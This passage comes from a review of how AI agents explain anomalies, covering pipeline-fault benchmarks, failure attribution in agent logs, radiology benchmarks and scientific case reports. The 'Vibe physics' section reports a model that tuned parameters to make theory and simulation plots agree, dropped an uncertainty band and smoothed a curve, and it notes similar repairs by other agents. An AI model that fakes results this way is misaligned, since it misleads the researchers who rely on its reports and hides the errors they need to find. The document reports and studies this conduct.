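The agents found the cause of silent errors less often, but when they did, they had always inspected at least half of the path. Error messages help partly because they can reveal the cause. If someone renames a column, for example, the message names the column that the next step can't find. In a pilot study, GPT-5 identified the cause of every such fault, but in 92 percent of these runs it had inspected less than half of the path. When Kwok and colleagues hid the detailed messages from GPT-5-mini, its accuracy across several types of fault fell from 35 to 10 percent, and it gave no unsupported answers. That test had only 20 runs per condition.

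On silent errors in the pilot, the GPT-5 models inspected about 96 percent of the path on average, but they often reached the step limit without deciding on a cause. GPT-5 still found the cause in 78 percent of these cases, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5-mini.

In one set of runs, GPT-5-mini named no cause 60 percent of the time, probably because it ran out of steps. With a limit of 35 steps, agents left at most 4 percent of cases unanswered. An evaluator who gives credit for abstaining might reward the missing answers as caution. When GPT-5-mini did name a cause, it was exactly right 88 percent of the time, but the sample was tiny, since the figures match 20 runs with eight answers, seven of them right. The older GPT-4o-mini always answered and was right 40 percent of the time, so it found slightly more causes overall.

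Agents were often better at recognizing the type of fault than at finding the faulty object, which was usually a table or column. The table shows pooled results for four types of fault. A join key is the column used to match rows in two tables.

| Fault | Right type | Right object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong join key | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| Renamed column | 94% | 76% | 71% |
| Duplicate records | 59% | 13% | 8% |
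| Missing values | 93% | 6% | 5% |

Missing values are probably so hard to trace because they look the same in every table they pass through. An agent can recognize them in any of those tables without learning where they entered.

Agents also ignored useful evidence. In one set of cases, the workspace included user reports of what looked wrong. GPT-5 opened these reports in 3.5 percent of runs, and the two smaller models never did. In a separate test, when the prompt pointed out the reports, GPT-5-mini read them every time and its accuracy rose from 46 to 71 percent. The prompt also told it to trace faults upstream, which may account for some of the gain.

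Even when an agent opens the right evidence, its answer may not depend on that evidence. In a small test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kwok and colleagues blocked evidence on the path as the agent opened it. Of 17 answers that had been correct and well supported without the blocking, only two changed. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere or not needed it.

### Failures in an agent's own log

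Agents that diagnose systems can themselves fail, and those failures also need to be explained. Even detecting a failure can be difficult. In the survey *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can finish a task without any visible irregularity and still fail, for instance because it stopped too early. Research on failure attribution usually starts from a run known to have failed and looks for the step that caused the failure.

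*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same pattern as the slow disk. At step 5, an agent assumes that a parameter is 40 without opening the configuration file. It uses this value in a calculation at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user then objects that the file sets the parameter to 42. The complaint is about step 20, but the error began at step 5 and carried through the calculation at step 12.

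SIRCA, the paper's method, works backward from the complaint. A language model classifies each relevant earlier step as introducing or inheriting the error, and the program connects these steps in a graph. The model then proposes repairs, and SIRCA favors those that would cut the paths from the error to the complaint with few changes. Nobody reruns the agent with the repair, so the repair's effect is only predicted.

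Jiang and colleagues tested SIRCA on Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which each log has one step labeled as decisive. On 126 fairly short logs, SIRCA found the exact step 44.4 percent of the time and came within one step 56.9 percent of the time. The best earlier method found the exact step about 32.5 percent of the time. On 58 longer logs, SIRCA found the exact step in 22 to 31 percent of cases, depending on the model it used. More capable models showed no clear advantage, but the best and worst results differed by only five logs.

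The Who&When logs contain no complaints, so SIRCA had to construct them from the information about each failure. Another 50 logs, from telecommunications work, included real complaints from users and could have several root causes. On these, SIRCA still found at least one root cause only 47 percent of the time. On average, only about 20 percent of the steps it named in a log were root causes, slightly less than for two simpler methods.

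These scores also depend on what counts as the decisive step. In the example, the agent could have avoided the failure by checking the file at step 12, so a different annotator might reasonably choose that step. Identifying the right step is also only part of an explanation, because the answer "step 5" leaves out why the agent skipped the file.

### How closely injected faults resemble real incidents

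Most of these benchmarks use small demonstration systems with one fault at a time. In a large production system, several faults can overlap, and an agent first has to work out which alarms belong together. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* leaves this problem out to isolate the reasoning.

Kwok and colleagues compared injected faults with errors that people had made. They took 40 incidents in which database users had written a faulty query, and built each query into an otherwise sound pipeline. Each query runs without an error message but doesn't answer the user's question. The pipelines and most of the data are artificial, so the incidents are only partly real.

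| Model | Injected faults | Users' errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but Sol did much better on the users' errors than on the injected faults, and the other two did much worse. An agent's accuracy on injected faults is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on real ones. The ranking of agents may carry over, but three models are too few to establish that.

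The real and injected sets test different skills. In an earlier comparison with ten of the users' errors, the two sets had no type of fault in common. Nearly all the real errors were misunderstandings of what the user wanted, while the injected faults were mostly technical defects such as duplicate records. Agents had to read the user's request to discover that anything was wrong, and they always did. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also inspected every object on the path but still blamed the wrong one in 30 and 55 percent of runs, respectively. The correct answer in these cases was always the report containing the user's query, so an agent that guessed this pattern could have scored perfectly without tracing anything.

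## Medical studies: from an abnormal finding to a diagnosis

Medical regulators treat detecting an anomaly and explaining it as separate functions. The US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes computer-aided detection software from computer-aided diagnosis software. Detection software marks parts of an image that may be abnormal. Diagnosis software also characterizes the disease, for example by estimating how likely a lump is to be cancer. A company that wants to sell software for both purposes needs evidence for each.

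Suppose a program marks a spot in the lung on a CT scan. The spot may be a tumor, an active infection or a scar, and the mark is correct in all three cases. The maker can test detection by comparing the program's marks with spots that radiologists have outlined, or by measuring whether doctors find more spots with its help. Neither test requires anyone to learn what the spots were, so approval for detection is not evidence that the software can diagnose them. To test diagnosis, the maker needs cases in which a biopsy or later scans established what the spot was.

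Models that write whole radiology reports both detect abnormalities and diagnose them. *RadMatch*, a scoring method published in September 2026, compares their reports with those of radiologists, finding by finding. On MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, the best model reported 49 percent of the significant findings. The five best models correctly diagnosed 74 to 91 percent of the significant findings they described. This is the closest medical figure to the share of detected anomalies that a model explains correctly. Even a model with the best result on both measures would report and correctly diagnose only about 45 percent of significant findings (0.49 × 0.91), and most of the rest would be findings it never mentioned.

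On CT scans, models reported at most 38 percent of the significant findings, and the five best diagnosed 64 to 82 percent of those they described. The diagnosis rates cover only the findings that models reported, which may be the easier ones. The answer key is itself a radiologist's report.

### Seeing a finding and interpreting it

In neurology, interpretation seemed to be a bigger problem than perception. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced Neural-MedBench, a set of 200 tasks based on 120 cases that combine brain scans with medical histories and notes. The team tested 16 models, and neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers by their main error. In 51 of them, the model had identified the key findings but combined them into the wrong diagnosis. In 27, it had misperceived the image. The other 22 involved gaps in knowledge, poor grounding in the evidence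 or invented visual details.

These shares describe only wrong answers. Suppose a model diagnoses 30 of 100 cases correctly, always from correct findings, and 51 percent of its 70 errors also follow correct findings. It then identifies the findings correctly in about 66 cases and diagnoses 30 of those correctly, so its explanation accuracy given detection is a little under half.

The cases were hard for physicians too. Senior physicians solved 12 of the 30 direct-diagnosis tasks, and GPT-5 solved 11. In simulated consultations over several rounds, GPT-5 was right 19.5 percent of the time and the physicians 15 percent. The paper's conclusion that clinicians consistently outperform the models doesn't fit these results, though the physicians scored higher on complex diseases, 35.5 percent to 28.3 percent.

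Two studies from 2026 place the main weakness in perception instead. In *RadSight*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models on progressively easier tasks. Models that wrote faulty reports also failed when asked whether a particular disease was present, and even when asked only where an abnormality was, how large it was or how dense. On questions about these basic properties, the best existing model scored 41 out of 100. The researchers then trained their own model, also called RadSight, on millions of perception questions, and it scored 54.

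Failing the easier question doesn't prove that poor perception caused the wrong diagnosis. A doctor can recognize fluid around a lung without measuring it, but a model got no credit for a size estimate that was off by more than 30 percent. The training results suggest that both perception and diagnostic skill matter. RadSight's accuracy score for CT reports was 15.9 without special training, 26.2 after training in perception, and 32.4 in a version trained on diagnosis.

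The other study, *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on the steps of reading 2,100 chest X-rays. Each model first classifies a given abnormality, such as fluid or pneumonia, as present or absent. It then checks whether an outline drawn around the abnormality is accurate, corrects the outline if necessary, and describes the abnormality's spread, location, severity and dominant side. For the first four rows of this table, the researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one before the next step. In the last row, any earlier mistake counted as a failure.

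| Step | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the abnormality | 84.3% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Judge the outline | 54.7% | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Correct the outline | 8.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Describe all four properties | 31.5% | 35.3% | 16.0% |
| Describe all four, with no earlier mistake | 13.4% | 11.7% | 7.3% |

The detection scores are less impressive than they look because two thirds of the X-rays showed the abnormality. One small model, MedGemma 1.5, scored 66.8 percent by nearly always answering yes. The low scores in the last two rows partly reflect strict grading. Gemini was right about the individual properties 57 to 88 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 30 percent of cases, slightly less than it did. Every model judged the outline correctly only about half the time, so that step alone removed about half of the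 cases from the last row.

The three studies used different cases, models and definitions of an error, which could account for much of their disagreement.

| Study | Cases | Models | Errors it can register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Difficult neurology cases with scans and notes | 16, including GPT-5 | Perception, reasoning, knowledge and others |
| Liu and colleagues | X-rays and CT scans | Mostly small open models | Wrong properties, locations, diseases and reports |
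| Choi and colleagues | Chest X-rays alone | 14, including GPT-5.4 | Perception only |

Jing's team chose cases for their diagnostic complexity and used baseline models to remove the trivial ones. That selection favors cases with findings that are visible but hard to interpret. Choi's team left out clinical reasoning, so its benchmark could not have detected a reasoning failure. The small models in Liu's comparison may be worse at interpreting visual detail than larger ones, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly on the finer tasks in CheXpercept.

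The error labels could matter most. A neurologist who reads a model's answer has to infer whether the model detected a finding in the scan. If the patient's notes mention the finding, the model can repeat it without having detected it, and its error then looks like a reasoning error. Conversely, CheXpercept counts a misplaced outline as a perception error even if the diagnosis would be the same.

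A more direct test is to describe the findings in words and see whether the diagnosis improves. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, which used 203 orthopedic cases. Models that received the images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, diagnosed fewer than 60 percent correctly, while two text-only models that received radiologists' reports instead, MedGPT and DeepSeek-R1, reached 83.3 and 70 percent. This suggests that perception limited the older image models, but the two groups contained different models, and a radiologist's report may state the diagnosis, such as a torn ligament, as well as the findings. Running one model on the same cases with and without a neutral description of the findings would better separate perception from diagnosis.

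### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) tested how well radiologists and AI models reach a final diagnosis in 50 difficult cases. Each case consists of a single X-ray, CT or MRI image without a patient history, and experts agreed that the image supports one definite diagnosis. An exact answer earned full credit, and a partly correct answer earned half credit. Four radiologists averaged 83 percent and four trainees averaged 45 percent. GPT-5, the best of five models tested in August 2025, scored 30 percent. In a separate test, using a higher reasoning setting increased GPT-5's average response time from 10 to 66 seconds but its accuracy only from 25 to 26 percent.

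The researchers also read the models' reasoning. In one X-ray, the patient's collarbone had separated from the tip of the shoulder blade. GPT-5 identified the raised collarbone but diagnosed a posterior shoulder dislocation, in which the head of the upper-arm bone slips backward out of its socket. That injury would not by itself raise the collarbone, so the diagnosis did not explain the model's finding.

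In another case, GPT-5 made its error earlier, when identifying the abnormality. The end of the patient's ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney, had ballooned into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this and reported cysts in two normal kidneys. It then diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, which fit the cysts it had reported.

The instructions may have caused a third error. GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones in a patient's foot but reported only one, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis. The prompt also did not allow any explanation in the answer, so the benchmark's accuracy figures measure only whether the final label was correct.

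Newer models did much better within months. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that in November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 percent through its web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs through its programming interface. Gemini correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had misdiagnosed. GPT-5 had alternated between two forms of folded bowel, then considered Crohn disease, and finally answered that the small bowel was folded. Gemini located the appendix, described its swelling and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five other conditions before answering.

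It is less clear whether Gemini outperformed the trainees. The original paper gives the trainees' scores as 57 percent on CT, 58 percent on MRI and 53 percent on X-rays. These average 56 percent, not 45 percent, over the 50 cases. By that figure, Gemini was roughly level with them.

A second version of the exam, released in July 2026, has 200 cases and lets models answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists. On the main measure, which also accounts for confidence, the radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

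The ranking changes because a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer earns, while an abstention loses none. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 for each of the 200 cases. A reader who answers every case with full confidence and gets 60 percent right earns 200 × 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 400 points. An equally confident reader who gets 50 percent right and 10 percent wrong, and abstains on the rest, earns 200 × 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 800 points despite fewer correct diagnoses. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

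### Diagnoses drawn from the text

A model that receives both an image and a patient's records can give the right diagnosis without using the image. Wang's team tested this by replacing the images in its orthopedic cases with images of unrelated body parts. A history of knee injury might come with a shoulder MRI, for example. The team asked the model for a diagnosis and the reasons for it, and the model passed if it pointed out the mismatch.

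Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 35 percent of cases, Llama 3.2 in 15.3 percent, GPT-4o in 8.8 percent and Qwen2-VL in 1 percent. In a typical failure, a model given a shoulder scan described a torn knee ligament. Newer models have replaced all four. The prompt did not mention that an image might be wrong, but anyone reading the scan would see at once that it showed the wrong joint.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) made the conflict harder to spot. They used 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, and asked models whether each patient had one of five conditions. In one test, they replaced the text accompanying the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite result, and in another they replaced the X-ray instead.

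| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| X-ray and contradictory text | 18% | 17% |
| Text and contradictory X-ray | 82% | 82% |

The fourth row shows the percentage of answers that agree with the X-ray, and the last row shows the percentage that agree with the text. A model that ignored the X-ray and read the text with 83 percent accuracy would score 83, 83, 17 and 83 percent in the four rows that include text. Both models scored within a point of those figures, so the X-rays had almost no effect on their answers. Telling models to give the image priority made no meaningful difference.

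Trusting the text can be reasonable. Suppose a model's reading of the text is right 83 percent of the time and its reading of the X-ray 67 percent, and the errors are independent. When the two conflict, the odds in favor of the text are

(0.83 × 0.33) ÷ (0.17 × 0.67), or about 2.4 to 1.

The text also had an advantage because software had derived the correct labels from radiologists' reports. But a hospital that uses a model to check a report wants an independent reading of the image, and a model that follows the text will repeat the report's mistakes.

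Restrepo and colleagues report that the contradictory text overturned 66 percent of Gemini's correct answers, but the share is probably higher. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83 to 17 percent, so at least 80 percent of its correct answers must have flipped (66 ÷ 83).

Older records did less harm. The researchers added up to five earlier reports, most on other body parts such as the knee or wrist, all written to suggest the opposite result. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86 to 84 percent and Gemini's from 86 to 85, while that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79 to 66. The stronger models could evidently ignore records that didn't concern the current X-ray, but they were much less able to ignore a wrong report presented as describing it.

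### A real signal from the wrong source

An imaging system can also base its answer on the image and still get the cause wrong, as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) showed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained an image classifier, a simpler kind of program than today's language models, on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH X-rays.

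The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5. The program reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

A likely reason is that X-rays carry traces of where they were taken. A program trained to identify the institution was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. In this dataset, about 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from the NIH. A program could therefore classify most of the X-rays correctly by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score for pneumonia and every NIH X-ray a low one.

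- With probability 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly.
- With probability 0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.25, both come from the same institution and the program ties, which counts as half.

The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, even though the program uses no information about the lungs. Zech's team also got 0.86 when they ranked the X-rays by institution alone.

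X-rays from Mount Sinai were far more likely to show pneumonia, so the signal did help predict the disease. But the institution is a confounder, a factor associated with both the image and the disease, and it doesn't explain why a particular patient's lung looks cloudy. Testing on more X-rays from the same two institutions would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works on those too. The test in Indiana revealed it because the traces in the image were not linked to the disease there.

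The 2018 program could only output a score. A language model that relied on the same shortcut could also write a fluent description of an infected lung, which would give a reader even less reason to suspect that its answer depended on the scanner.

### Hard cases and rare diseases

AI systems have also done very well on cases that doctors find difficult, though many of the tests grade only the final diagnosis. The British radiologists' exam included one such test until 2025. Candidates had 35 minutes for 30 X-rays and wrote either "normal" or the key diagnosis for each. Each correct answer earned two points and the pass mark was 54 out of 60, so candidates could miss only three. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a radiology model, uses a reconstruction of this test alongside its replacement, in which 25 abnormal cases earn up to five marks each. The old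 test is a demanding check on recognizing disease, but a candidate who recognizes a fracture by its outline gets the same two points as one who can explain the injury.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) includes the search for a diagnosis in its test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short summary and has to ask questions and order tests, each of which has a price. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis.

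With OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80 percent of the cases correctly, compared with an average of 20 percent for 21 practicing physicians. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they could not search the internet or consult colleagues. On its own, o3 was right about 79 percent of the time but spent more than three times as much on tests, so the panel's main benefit was lower testing costs. A model judge compared the final diagnosis with the published one, so the 80 percent doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

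The Decoder reports that two more recent systems, MIRA and AMIE, did about as well as general practitioners in simulated consultations. RadLE 2.0 argues that such systems should not decide alone until they can tell when to hand a case over.

Rare diseases are a hard test of whether a system can generate the right hypothesis, because a doctor may never have seen the disease. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which searches medical literature and databases of similar cases, then checks its candidate diagnoses against the evidence. Given standardized lists of symptoms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57 percent of cases on average, 24 percentage points more than the next-best method.

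Clinical experts also reviewed DeepRare's reasoning, with 95.4 percent agreement. Their review is better evidence than a correct diagnosis alone, because a doctor can follow the cited sources. It doesn't prove that the diagnosis depended on those sources.

Other studies grade the reasoning directly. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, used a ten-point scale for how well a doctor summarizes a case, lists possible diagnoses and justifies the choice among them. OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have long surpassed, earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 80 for residents. The scale may favor a model that writes everything down, because doctors often leave out steps they consider obvious. Still, the result is strong evidence that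 language models can get from findings to a diagnosis, at least when the findings are given in words.

*Performance comparison of cutting edge large language models* scores the accuracy of seven older models on 106 questions from a radiology training exam, first by their selected answers alone and then with an adjustment for the reasoning behind them. *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning* (Hall, 2026) describes an April 2026 study that examined the clinical reasoning of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 written cases. According to The Decoder, the study found that the models were not ready for clinical use without supervision.

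## Case reports from physics, chemistry and biology

Scientists have begun to write case reports, like those doctors publish about unusual patients, on single investigations in which an AI system encountered something unexpected and proposed a cause. Nobody planted a fault or wrote an answer key beforehand, so the conditions are close to those of ordinary research. One well-documented case proves that a system can explain an anomaly correctly, or that it can go wrong in a certain way, but it doesn't show how often either happens, because people choose which investigations to write up.

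Suppose agents investigate 1,000 anomalies and explain 300 of them correctly. If researchers publish 20 percent of the correct explanations and 2 percent of the wrong ones, readers see 60 successes and 14 failures, so the success rate appears to be 81 percent instead of 30 percent. Striking failures also attract attention, and if critics publicize another 70 of the wrong explanations, the apparent rate drops to 42 percent. Commercial interest adds to the bias, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all publicized cases in which their own models did well.

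### A shift in simulated collisions

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, describe a success from November. They had an agent based on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex rebuild a published analysis of simulated collisions at the CEPC, a particle collider that China may build. In these collisions, a Higgs boson decays into two Z bosons, and each Z decays into two muons. Physicists use the muons' directions to calculate I₃, which measures how strongly the two Z bosons are correlated. A value above 2 means they are more strongly correlated than classical physics allows.

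The agent's results matched the published ones to within 2 percent but contained an anomaly. I₃ was 2.691 when calculated from the muons as the collision produced them and 2.774 when calculated from what the simulated detector recorded. The physicists asked the agent to explain the difference and did not suggest a reason.

The agent first looked for the step at which the shift arose. It recalculated I₃ after each stage of the detector simulation but kept the muons' original directions, so I₃ could change only because events had dropped out. The largest change, 0.043, came from the isolation test, which discards a muon if other particles in a cone around it carry too much momentum. When the agent repeated the calculation with the directions at each stage of the simulation, the change was 0.040. Discarding muons at random would not have biased the average, but the test passed between 88.7 and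 90.1 percent of muons depending on their angle, which gave some directions more weight than others.

Muons may have failed the isolation test because they lay close to jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce, but the agent found that the simulation's list of jets couldn't support this explanation. For 37.5 percent of the muons, the nearest jet was at a distance of exactly zero, because the list included the muon itself as part of a jet. A second, cleaned list couldn't support it either, because the software compiled that list after the isolation test and partly from that test's results.

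The agent then measured the angular distance from each muon to the two quarks that the collision had originally produced.

| Distance to the nearer quark | Muons that passed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 8.6% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 14.3% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 67.7% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 90.7% |
| Above 1.50 | 97 to 99% |

The cone has a radius of 0.5, so the pass rate jumps at the distance where the quark moves out of the cone. The agent also traced 43 percent of the momentum of the photons in the cone to radiation from muons and 56 percent to decaying particles from the jets. The controls thus ruled out the first way of measuring nearby jets, but an improved version of the idea behind it held up.

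The evidence that quarks make nearby muons fail is overwhelming. The shift in I₃ (0.083, standard error 0.036) and the part of it due to isolation (0.043, standard error 0.019) are much less certain. An early sample of 1,000 events had put the isolation part at 0.661, about fifteen times the later estimate. Gao and colleagues did not rely on that figure and enlarged the sample to 200,000 events. If the agent had tried to explain the early figure, it would have been explaining mostly noise and an outdated definition.

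Physicists also contributed to the result by approving the definitions of the stages, judging whether the proposed controls made physical sense and deciding what to claim. The paper lists their main interventions but not every message, so nobody can tell how far the agent would have got alone.

The agent also explained a simpler anomaly. The masses of some muon pairs had changed by up to 0.45 GeV, about four times the mass of a muon. The agent traced the change to a program that received muons listed as massless, gave them their normal mass and redistributed the recoil among the particles.

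### Removing a discrepancy without explaining it

In *Vibe physics*, a guest essay Anthropic published in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) describes a model that handled discrepancies quite differently. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, through a particle theory calculation involving the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from a collision between an electron and a positron. The standard approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem he could have solved himself and communicated with the model only through text prompts.

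Within days, Claude produced a 20-page draft with plots in which theory and simulation agreed. When Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3, the model replied that it had been "masking the problem". He found that it had adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later he asked for a band showing three standard kinds of uncertainty. The model left one out because its variations seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

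Agents made similar repairs in the synthetic organisms and in the simulated physics world with invisible particles. A mismatch between theory and simulation is a clue to an error, and adjusting the plot removes that clue.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can compute separately. Every later result depended on it. The model had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and the formula looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. He spent hours confirming where the error was, then told the model that one part was wrong and had to be derived from first principles. The model corrected the formula and everything that followed. As with the robots in LEAF, the model could fix the error once someone identified the cause.

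Claude could not identify the tests physicists normally apply to such a calculation, but once Schwartz named one, it ran the test in about five minutes, and each test revealed more bugs. He also had GPT and Gemini check the work. They caught some of Claude's errors, though in a few cases all three models missed the same terms. Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

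The work produced a paper with a new factorization theorem in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper's final plot looks much like the one the model had faked, so nobody could have found the deception by checking whether the plot looked right.

Peer review does not always include an expert who checks every step. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim on a published paper that contained an idea from an AI system. It took Oppenheim a while to realize that the paper was nonsense. He expects more such papers to pass review because they look technically correct.

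### Errors that an audit found in other people's papers

An AI system that audits published research also deals with anomalies when it finds a mismatch between a paper's claim and the evidence and attributes it to author error. In November 2026, the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replies that many of these supposed errors were mistakes by the AI.

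The audit was smaller than the announcement suggested. Handmer's system screened about 50,000 papers for signs such as copied text or leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. It examined only 659 papers in depth, and the 872 errors come from those. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to check some entries on papers he knew.

The first entry concerns a 2015 study of simulated galaxies. Heavier galaxies generally contain a larger share of heavy elements, and the study reported that its simulations matched how this relation has changed over cosmic time. Astronomers infer the share of heavy elements from a galaxy's light using conversion formulas, called calibrations, that give conflicting results. According to the audit, the match depended on mixing calibrations for galaxies from different periods.

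Torrey thought the word "match" was perhaps generous but not an error, because the evidence supported it. The audit's proposed correction also relied on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids because each one has known problems. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the study, since he is an author of a paper that criticizes the same claim. The system noticed a real weakness but misclassified it. When physicists regraded benchmark answers, the usual mistake was the opposite, with a correct model appearing wrong because of a faulty question or answer key.

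Torrey looked at only a few entries, and he chose papers he knew, so we can't tell from his findings how many of the 872 are false. A larger check of a different system gave a better result. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to look for mistakes in papers on artificial intelligence. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. If the astrophysics audit were equally precise, about 146 of the 872 errors it reported would still be false.

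The two audits looked for different things. The program in *To Err Is Human* checked only for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables, where a reader can work out the right answer. Whether a simulation "matches" observations depends partly on what the field accepts, and a system that works from the papers without those standards can easily get this wrong.

Such claims are easiest to check in mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was his own paper from 2023, which contained a subtle calculation that had worried him for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem described certain sets incorrectly, so it located the faulty step as well as detecting an error. Five flags are a small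 sample, and a system whose flags were right only half the time would still get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

### Crystals at the A-Lab

Chemistry's best-known dispute of this kind began in November 2023, when Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described the A-Lab in *Nature*. In this laboratory in Berkeley, California, robots mix and heat powders, and software decides what they have made. The team reported that in 17 days the lab had produced 41 of 58 target compounds, all new.

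Each heated powder gave an unfamiliar X-ray diffraction pattern that needed an explanation, though nothing had gone wrong in the lab. X-rays scatter off the atoms in a crystal and form peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. The lab's software used specialized neural networks, not a language model, to compare the measured pattern with those it had calculated for possible compounds. Its explanation was often that the powder contained the new compound the lab had set out to make.

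Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the patterns themselves and concluded, in a March 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, that the lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated fits were poor. In many other cases, the software had overlooked disorder. The predicted compounds had each metal in its own fixed positions, but metals can also share positions at random, and the disordered versions were often already known.

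A simplified crystal shows how X-rays can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose metals A and B alternate in an ordered crystal, and that an atom scatters X-rays in proportion to its number of electrons, Z. The ordered crystal then has extra peaks that the disordered one lacks. Compared with the main peaks, their strength is roughly

((Z_A − Z_B) ÷ (Z_A + Z_B))².

For iron, with 26 electrons, and antimony, with 51, this is (25 ÷ 77)², or about 11 percent. Peaks of that size should be visible, so if they are missing, the ordered compound is not there. For iron and manganese, which has 25 electrons, it is (1 ÷ 51)², or about 0.04 percent. Noise would easily hide peaks that small, so an ordinary X-ray pattern can't identify the arrangement, and the lab would need another method, such as neutron scattering.

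Ceder conceded that an experienced person could fit the patterns better than the software, but defended the lab as a demonstration that robots can plan and carry out syntheses. That defense is reasonable, since the lab did make powders, often close to its targets, but it doesn't address the dispute over what those powders were. The critics had stronger evidence on that question because their explanation accounted for the absence of expected peaks.

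### Explanations that biologists already had

Biologists have tested AI systems on anomalies for which the biologists had an unpublished explanation. That explanation can serve almost as an answer key, as long as it has not leaked.

In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a puzzle from their own research. Certain stretches of DNA spread between bacteria by using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The same stretches appear in quite different species, even though a phage can usually infect only a narrow range of hosts.

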